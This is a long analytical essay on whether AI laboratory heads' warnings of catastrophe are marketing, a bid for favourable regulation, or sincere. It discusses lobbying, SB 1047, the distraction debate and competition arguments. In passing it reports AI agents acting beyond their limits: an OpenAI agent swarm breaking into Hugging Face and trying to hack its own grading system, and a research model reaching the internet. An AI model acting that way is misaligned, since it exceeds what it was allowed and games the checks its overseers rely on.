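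The strategy has become harder to sustain. Since July 2026 several leading laboratories, including Anthropic, have disclosed that their AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. It is also doubtful that any of this affects sales much. The Paypers credits Anthropic's growth chiefly to Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and programmers can see whether it works. In 2025 nearly a quarter of the company's revenue came from two customers, who presumably tested the product carefully before spending that much.

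The advertising argument is more promising when applied to staff. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks of complaining about safety, which suggests that a reputation for taking the danger seriously helps a laboratory hire worried researchers. Bristow and colleagues are probably right that the work also sounds more important when the fate of humanity depends on it. But laboratories pay extremely well, and the share sale was expected to make thousands of current and former Anthropic employees paper millionaires, so it is hard to say how much the mission adds. The danger can also drive people away, as it did Jacob Coxon.

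### When fear is bad for business

By the autumn of 2026, the companies had reason to want the public to be less afraid. Axios described the laboratories that September as "in full panic" because they believed that people disliked AI and despised data centres. Their worst case was that both American parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Axios added that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see this as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". Warnings that many people recognise as advertising, and resent, no longer work as advertising.

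Anthropic told investors much the same thing, more drily, in its filing. It wrote that a serious accident with *any* company's AI could cause "public backlash" and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, about twice the share in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June. Gizmodo found that SpaceX mentioned a possible user backlash over offensive images made by its chatbot, but apparently didn't mention opposition to AI itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks. That reputation includes both his public warnings and his quarrels with the American government.

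According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, some investors were nervous about growing hostility to AI and about what a Democratic Congress might do in 2027. They had reason to be, because a local campaign against a data centre can delay the computing power even a laboratory with impressive models needs to make money.

The companies' own warnings may have caused only part of this hostility. Axios says that until September it centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, and people can object to higher power bills without having heard warnings about extinction. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* puts more of the blame on the founders. It says they told the public for years that their product might replace people or do worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them.

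The same piece recalls that at a conference in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, but he was linking doom and profit seven years before ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't have invented the alarm to sell the chatbot. The remark doesn't show whether he was frightened, because he was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and stood to profit from great companies.

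Commercial harm in 2026 doesn't prove that the warnings were bad marketing in 2023, when the audience was different. The laboratories needed money and attention then, and they got both while the public was mostly curious. By 2026 they needed building permits, electricity and the tolerance of voters. A company could have chosen alarm as a sales technique and later lost control of its effects.

Amodei's recent conduct is harder to fit into that story. In September 2026, with the share sale weeks away and the public already hostile, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He also called for the whole industry to slow down. Perhaps he judged that investors would see promise in a warning that voters found threatening. But nobody has produced an equivalent of Acheson's admission about NSC 68, in which a laboratory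 head says privately that the danger is smaller than he claims. Without one, the charge that laboratory heads knowingly exaggerate the danger as marketing remains a guess.

Some of AI's critics have grown impatient with the marketing explanation. Blix, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, accepts that there is plenty of hype but argues that it is "dangerously inadequate" to call AI snake oil and the people who predict doom advertisers when people are already losing their jobs to the technology. Readers who learn only that the warnings are advertisements may also conclude that the product doesn't work, but Anthropic's revenue suggests that it does.

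## Whether the warnings win favourable rules or distract from present harms

A company's warnings about AI can benefit it by influencing legislators, even if they win it no customers. Critics describe two ways this might happen. In one, fear of AI leads governments to write rules that large laboratories can afford to follow and small rivals can't. In the other, talk of a future catastrophe distracts governments from regulating the harm that companies' products do now, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software. These accounts are hard to reconcile because the first requires strict rules and the second requires weak ones. A company could want both only if the strict rules covered future models and the weak ones covered its current products.

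### Baptists and bootleggers

In the late 1970s the American economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations and looked for ways to make them cheaper. He expected companies to be grateful, but some of their representatives feared he would get the rules abolished. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained their behaviour using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. Officials are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

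Yandle thought that companies want regulation to protect them from competition, new technology and lost profits. His oldest example is from the thirteenth century, when London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to have the dimensions of London cloth. Londoners already met this standard, so it favoured them without banning weavers from other towns.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory is about who gains from a rule, whether or not the Baptists are right about drink. It is easy to apply too freely, since almost any rule helps somebody. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude". According to the Cato Institute, he concluded that lasting social regulation needs the support of "two distinctly different groups". If the theory applies to AI, a laboratory head may belong to both groups, warning of AI's dangers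 while gaining from the rules meant to limit them.

### A licence to build AI

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman proposed a new federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). Senators from both parties liked the idea, and the law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among its supporters.

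A licence can keep competitors out even if nobody intends it to. An applicant has to pay for tests, lawyers and security regardless of its size, and it has to wait for approval while licensed companies keep selling. The licensing agency would probably ask the leading laboratories what safe practice looks like, and might then adopt their procedures as the standard. Models that developers give away are harder to license because nobody can recall the copies.

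This objection doesn't apply to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, because it would never reach Altman's threshold. But a company that wants to overtake OpenAI has to cross it eventually, and would then need a permission that OpenAI already had.

Three weeks after the hearing, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned this into a general attack on AI regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that the country was in a "full-blown moral panic about AI" and used Yandle's categories to explain who was exploiting it. In his account, the Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and free, open-source models.

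He accepts that some of the people who built AI are Baptists, and that Baptists who are right can still provide cover for a cartel. So his argument about motives doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated. He argues separately that it is exaggerated, on the ground that AI is a machine with no wants of its own.

He also stretches Yandle's idea a long way when he writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Yandle's bootlegger gains from the law itself, whereas a researcher on a grant gains from public concern whether or not any law follows. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed the link for one such accusation and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

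Andreessen has a stake in the matter too. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in technology start-ups that new rules might burden. Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* that the firm declined to say which "big companies" he meant. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z uses the same argument to justify its own political programme. The firm also invests in OpenAI, the company that his description seems to fit best.

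### What the laboratories did when a law was near

If Andreessen is right, the large laboratories will back rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, both at hearings and when a bill is moving through a legislature, but for years OpenAI mostly did not do this.

OpenAI asked European officials for lighter rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had written to them in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, to argue that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. At the time, the officials were considering whether the EU's AI Act should impose its heavier duties on general-purpose models like GPT-3. The final Act did not class such models as high-risk in themselves.

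California's SB 1047 was a better test, because it dealt with catastrophes and would have bound companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

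The bill's thresholds determined who would have paid. It covered a new model only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it and spent more than $100 million on the computing power. If plans and audits had cost $5 million per model, they would have added less than 5% to the cost of training, so the bill could hardly have stopped anyone who could afford to train such a model. A start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would have had no obligations. The direct cost would have fallen on a handful of companies, including OpenAI.

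Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Meta gave away its Llama models and would have been responsible for future ones above the threshold. It might have stopped releasing them, and then companies that built on Llama would have lost a free alternative to OpenAI. A bootlegger in OpenAI's position should have welcomed that. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it cared more about its own costs and freedom than about handicapping its competitors.

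In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft federal bill with a different threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. They would have to publish safety plans and pay independent auditors to check compliance every six months, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

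A newcomer would do better under this draft than under a licence, because a laboratory with billions from investors but few sales would be exempt. The burden would be heaviest once a company grew just past the revenue threshold. If the two yearly audits cost $10 million together, such a mid-sized company would spend 2% of its revenue on them, which is unlikely to ruin it. Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, would spend about 0.03% at that pace.

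A three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI may be the more valuable part for the largest companies. OpenAI has pursued a single set of rules by more than one route. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* reported in June that the company wanted key states to pass identical laws that would together work like a national one. Its top strategist calls this "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, discusses that strategy alongside a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president helps finance the super PAC, which wants Congress to override the states. Either route could give a company one set of rules instead of fifty, which is worth money even if the rules are fairly strict.

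Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the super PAC, Leading the Future, while Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million. The group opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and by October 2026 it was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress. Andreessen, who had accused AI executives of wanting a cartel, was therefore funding the same campaign against strict regulation as Brockman. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI's leaders wanted burdensome licences to keep Andreessen's start-ups out.

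OpenAI replies that the Brockmans gave their own money. According to the *New York Times*, they backed out of a pledge of another $25 million. Anthropic took the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A theory that assumes the laboratories share a single interest can't explain why they paid for opposing campaigns.

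### OpenAI changes its position

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass binding safety rules before it adjourned in December. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The company wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reports of serious incidents. It admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of these measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI also asked for evaluation "gates" before release. These are close to the licence Altman described in 2023 and could delay OpenAI's own models.

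Critics close to the White House said the laboratories wanted to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. But OpenAI asked for rules that would apply only to the few companies with the most powerful models and would not restrict open models. A company trying to form a cartel would be unlikely to exempt the free models that compete with its own. Still, OpenAI may have proposed the exemption to win support, and Congress would set the thresholds for which companies the rules cover.

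OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains what they require:

- SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for organisations that assess AI's risks, but does not itself oblige developers to hire them.
- AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and record-keeping.
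- AB 1864 requires manufacturers and suppliers of gene-synthesis products to restrict access to dangerous sequences.
- SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits.

Only the chatbot bill imposes substantial new duties on a company for offering AI to the public, and it concerns a present harm. SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on the same day that OpenAI published its endorsement. A company risks little by supporting a bill that is about to pass anyway. The request to Congress is better evidence that OpenAI would accept limits, because Congress could grant it in a form the company disliked.

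Twenty days later Brockman and five other technology executives signed President Trump's AI safety accord. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their systems from hacking in unintended ways, but the accord is voluntary. A company can accept a weak measure and still ask for a stronger one without contradicting itself. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, was unimpressed and told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

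The timing gives him some support. On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, Axios expected Washington to be harsher on AI companies afterwards, and a company that expects rules has good reason to help write them. But OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July, so its executives also had a new reason to think rules were necessary. We can't tell from the dates alone which reason mattered more.

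When Lehane made his request, more than three years after Altman's testimony, Congress had created neither a licensing agency nor binding safety rules for the most powerful models. If the warnings were meant to win the laboratories a protected market, they had not yet done so in the United States.

### The distraction argument

The opposite complaint is that warnings of catastrophe help companies to avoid rules. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. According to the elite-engineered theory of panic, the powerful have a similar motive, which is to draw attention away from a problem they won't solve. But a warning can distract people even if the speaker doesn't mean it to.

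Most versions of the complaint appeared in newspapers and blogs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) formalises it roughly as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame that discussion around future risks; and (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
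2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the pause letter, so his employer would like the argument to fail. But the paper gives its reasons openly, and some are much better than others.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the authors dispute the premises. On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have both attracted the money and caused the fear. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms.

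Many people besides the executives signed the extinction statement. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down the danger, as tobacco companies did. Swoboda and his co-authors therefore attribute the executives' prominence to their money and power. Altman's request for a licence is also hard to call self-regulation.

Their reply to the claim about framing is weaker. They point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But one embarrassing failure is weak evidence of what Google emphasises to legislators. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators, and infer that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could silence its employees about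 present problems and still talk freely about distant ones. Their better point, which the politics of 2026 support, is that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people may demand more of it.

Those who reject the distraction argument have good examples from US policy. Governor Newsom of California signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. If the warnings were distracting from present harms, we would expect roughly the reverse.

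They dispute the second premise by denying that attention is a fixed quantity. Interest in AI ethics grew or held steady during 2023, judging by internet searches and the funding of organisations that work on it. They concede that some choices conflict. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean their training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider a waste of effort.

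Their version of the argument is easier to defeat than it needs to be, because its first premise asserts all four effects and fails if any one is missing. A critic could drop the claim about investment and argue from legislation alone, on the grounds that lawmakers who spend a session on superintelligence have less time for deepfakes. To answer that critic, we would need to know how lawmakers spent their time.

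### What doomsday headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence concerns ordinary readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to content rather than tone.

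Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
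|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, with a rise of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harm, and in Study 1 people came to think AI more capable of causing it. In every group in Study 3, participants thought immediate harm was more likely than existential harm.

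One result favours the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of a possible nine. The effect narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051) and disappeared in the larger Study 3. The paper's title is a little too confident for such mixed results. Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

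The experiments also could not show what happens in a legislature. Participants can rate both dangers as serious, but a committee has to choose a subject for its next hearing. And because the control group had lived through a year of public warnings by early 2024, the researchers could measure only the effect of five more headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

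### Whether official agendas shifted

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that examines automated decision-making, argues that agendas did shift. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI executives found a new method, which is to talk about enormous future risks so that present ones look small and governments trust the technology's makers to manage it.

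He supports this with a comparison over time. He writes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In her speech of September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

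Kayser-Bril is right that existential risk had become much more prominent by 2023, but he overstates the contrast with 2016. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which mentioned a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct but concluded that such fears should have little effect on current policy. By the autumn of 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, people were discussing existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that November the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

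It is much less clear that attention to present harms fell. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that when Altman proposed a licence at a Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal had opened that hearing by talking about personal data, disinformation and inequality. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many of the new laws covered matters such as police use of AI, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising.

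Hatz and colleagues also surveyed 524 local officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 more in May and June of 2023, when the extinction statement was in the news. Most officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Support for regulation rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans. ChatGPT alone could explain that rise, but the officials were clearly still aware of ordinary harms.

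These figures are a limited test. Many state legislatures adjourn by early summer, so the extinction statement came too late to affect some 2023 laws. Nobody knows how many more bills on present harms legislators would have written if the laboratory heads had kept quiet.

The timing of European legislation doesn't fit well with the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act two weeks after the extinction statement, and the final law it approved in 2024 kept the rules on discrimination and other present harms. The Commission formally proposed to delay parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and argued mainly that the rules burdened European business. The changes, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants,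 until December 2027 at the earliest. People whom such software treats unfairly will wait longer for protection, as Kayser-Bril would expect. But companies in every industry complain about the cost of regulation, and can do so without mentioning extinction. The same changes also banned AI-generated intimate imagery, which is a present harm.

Showing that the warnings distracted legislators would require an example of a rule about present harm that they dropped because existential risk took its place. The Obernolte and Trahan draft could become such a case. It combines federal duties concerning catastrophic risk, which it defines as a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, with a freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. Those laws could include rules against biased training data as well as safety rules. States could still regulate how people *use* AI, which would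 let them act against most deepfakes and unfair hiring software.

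## Whether someone can believe the warning and keep building

Critics who can't show that laboratory heads profit from alarm have a simpler reason to doubt them. The people who say AI might kill everyone keep building more powerful versions of it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought the news read like satire and wished there were somebody who could do something about it.

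### Newport's dilemma

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, turned this complaint into an argument in *Dear AI Companies*, a June 2026 blog post summarising his *New York Times* op-ed. He calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The last straw for him was an Anthropic report about AI that might improve itself beyond human control. His argument is roughly as follows.

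1. The heads of the laboratories either believe that their products could lead to disaster or they don't.
2. If they believe it, they must stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the other laboratories.
3. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.
4. They have not stopped.
5. So they are either doing something terrible or deceiving the public.

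None of this shows that the executives are lying. Concluding that they don't believe the warning because they haven't stopped assumes that people give up work they think is terribly dangerous to others, and many don't. One of Newport's readers replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew that their business threatened humanity and carried on. A laboratory head might believe his warning and continue because he loves the work, wants to be first or likes being rich. He would be sincere, though by Newport's standard he would also be behaving terribly.

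Newport also treats belief as a yes-or-no matter. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 5% doesn't expect one, but he isn't inventing the danger either. A surgeon is right to warn a patient that an operation carries a 5% risk of death, and she may still operate. But her patient can refuse, while nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk from AI. That difference gives some force to Jacob Coxon's charge that the companies are gambling with our lives.

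Newport wants the companies to explain what their products do, justify the cost and affirm that they intend no existential damage. As a computer scientist, he assures readers that companies can build useful, even revolutionary, products on this technology without fear of such damage. He doesn't argue in the post for this claim about the size of the danger. If he is wrong, a company that took his advice would be hiding a danger it knew about, which is what his reader accuses the fossil fuel companies of doing.

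### The reply from competition

Ford's excuse is absurd because a burning truck mostly hurts the people in it or near it. If Ford stops making trucks, fewer trucks burn, whatever its competitors do. The disaster that the heads of AI labs describe could come from any company's model and would kill people who had never used it. If one company stopped building, it might therefore make nobody safer, and it might increase the danger if it had been more careful than the rest.

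Amodei (2026) relies on this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argues that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds that Anthropic's founders thought the company's existence could make AI less dangerous overall. He calls the method a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract staff and sometimes customers, so competitors copy them. He asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

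An example with invented numbers shows how the head of a laboratory can call the race dangerous and stay in it without contradicting himself. Suppose he puts the chance of disaster at 10% if his company stays among the leaders, 15% if it withdraws, and 3% if all the laboratories slow down together and can verify that the others are doing the same. He should then continue, because withdrawing alone would raise the risk by five percentage points, but he should also strongly want a joint slowdown, which would lower it by seven.

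Newport could answer that the laboratory should leave *and* campaign for the others to stop. Let r be the chance that its departure would shock governments into imposing the joint slowdown. The risk after it leaves is 3% × r + 15% × (1 − r), which is below 10% only if r is more than about 42%. If a company that stays can also help bring about a slowdown, r has to be higher still.

The defence fails if the laboratory's own presence speeds up the race enough. The 10% has to include the effect of how competitors respond. If they sped up to keep pace with the laboratory, and this added six points, the true figure for staying would be 16% and withdrawing would be safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that something like this is happening, because Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too and its safety standards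 are too low to make up for it. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind, only less powerfully. So a laboratory could follow the leaders at a distance, an option Newport's dilemma leaves out.

The defence also holds only if the builder's care makes a large difference. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz remarks that Amodei *has* to believe this, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Someone who thought disaster almost certain whoever built the technology might put the risk at 90% if the careful builder stays and 91% if it leaves. Staying would then reduce the risk by only one percentage point, and speeding up development even slightly would cancel that gain.

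A company that cared only about money would offer the same defence. Its chief executive might privately put the risk at one in a thousand and still tell the public that his departure would leave the field to worse people. Nobody can check the 15%, because it applies to a world in which the company has left. Every laboratory head can also claim that his own company is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right.

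### What a believer would do

The two kinds of executive should still behave differently in some ways. Someone who really believed the illustrative figures would ask for limits that were binding, verifiable and applied to his own company, since only those could bring the risk down to 3%. He would also accept some delays on his own, even though they cost money. For example, a short delay might lower the risk from his own model by one percentage point and raise the risk from careless competitors by half a point.

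An executive who cared only about profit would still hold back when the law, security or the company's reputation gave him a reason to. He might also ask for limits on all developers if he expected governments to refuse, or if he was ahead and wanted to keep his lead. Asking for limits is therefore weaker evidence that he believes the warning than holding back when it loses the company money and he has no other reason to do it.

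### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to restrain itself regardless of what anyone else did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed the protections the company would need for models at each level of capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, summarized the promise by saying that if the company thought its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

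On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the policy without that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", while a board member was glad to stop "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In its announcement, quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), the company warned that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

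That is the competition defence again, and anyone who accepts the 10% and 15% should agree with it. But competitors existed in 2023 too. Anthropic explained that it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but that it had not. A less charitable explanation is that the promise was easy to make while dangerous models were far off and became harder to keep as they got closer. Both explanations fit the dates. The change also shows how little a promise binds a company when nobody else can enforce it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company revised the policy another four times by 8 July.

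### Amodei's request for a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei was asking for little. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei's essay of that month ruled out most strong measures on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By 12 September, when he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei had changed his mind. His first reason was that since about the summer AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thought every laboratory should act as if this had happened to it.

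He proposed three steps, borrowing his title phrase from the employees' letter of July.

1. Each leading laboratory gives outside evaluators, such as the testing nonprofit METR, the same sort of access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
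3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that the evaluators would publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. For the third step, Amodei listed several levels of ambition, from a ban on plainly dangerous uses to a general slowdown or pause. He thought a general slowdown was unlikely soon because governments would struggle to verify it and some might cheat.

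Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that others demanded in 2023. He said the models of that time could hardly act in the world, and studying them for signs of deception would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal in an extra year or two. But he stressed that "pacing does not mean halting", so even his plan falls well short of what Newport thinks someone who believes the warning must do.

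Someone who believed the illustrative figures would ask for most of this plan, since it covers Anthropic and includes a way to check. But Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and a general slowdown tends to preserve the companies' ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning. He accepts that Amodei may be truly worried but thinks the industry can't regulate itself. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes there that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

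Amodei could reply that a laboratory needs money to stay among the leaders. That reply follows from the defence, but the same reasoning would justify almost any other step that made Anthropic bigger.

Rivals supported the plan in public, though not all of them meant the same thing. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and said that companies need not wait for new laws. Hassabis agreed that a slower pace was necessary. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but didn't want a handful of companies to control the technology, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself would probably not slow, though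 companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test, not in a product on sale.

The governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. If both governments reacted like this to the head of a leading laboratory, it is hard to believe that his resignation or his company's closure would have had close to a 42% chance of producing a joint slowdown. On these figures, a lower chance helps the case for staying. The governments' resistance also means that a cynical executive could have asked for global limits in September without much fear of getting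 them.

### Pauses with and without an incident

The laboratories have also held back some of their own work since July.

| Step | Length | Trigger the company gave | Other reasons to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model (August 2026) | A little over two weeks | Agents that behaved in unintended ways | Security, legal exposure and bad publicity after the Hugging Face attack |
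| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September 2026) | 11 days | A research model that reached the internet | The same |
| Anthropic postpones training of its next model (announced November 2026) | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei | Protection against theft; reputation |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve later ones (announced November 2026) | 14 days for each model | The risk of runaway self-improvement | A precedent for rules that would bind competitors |

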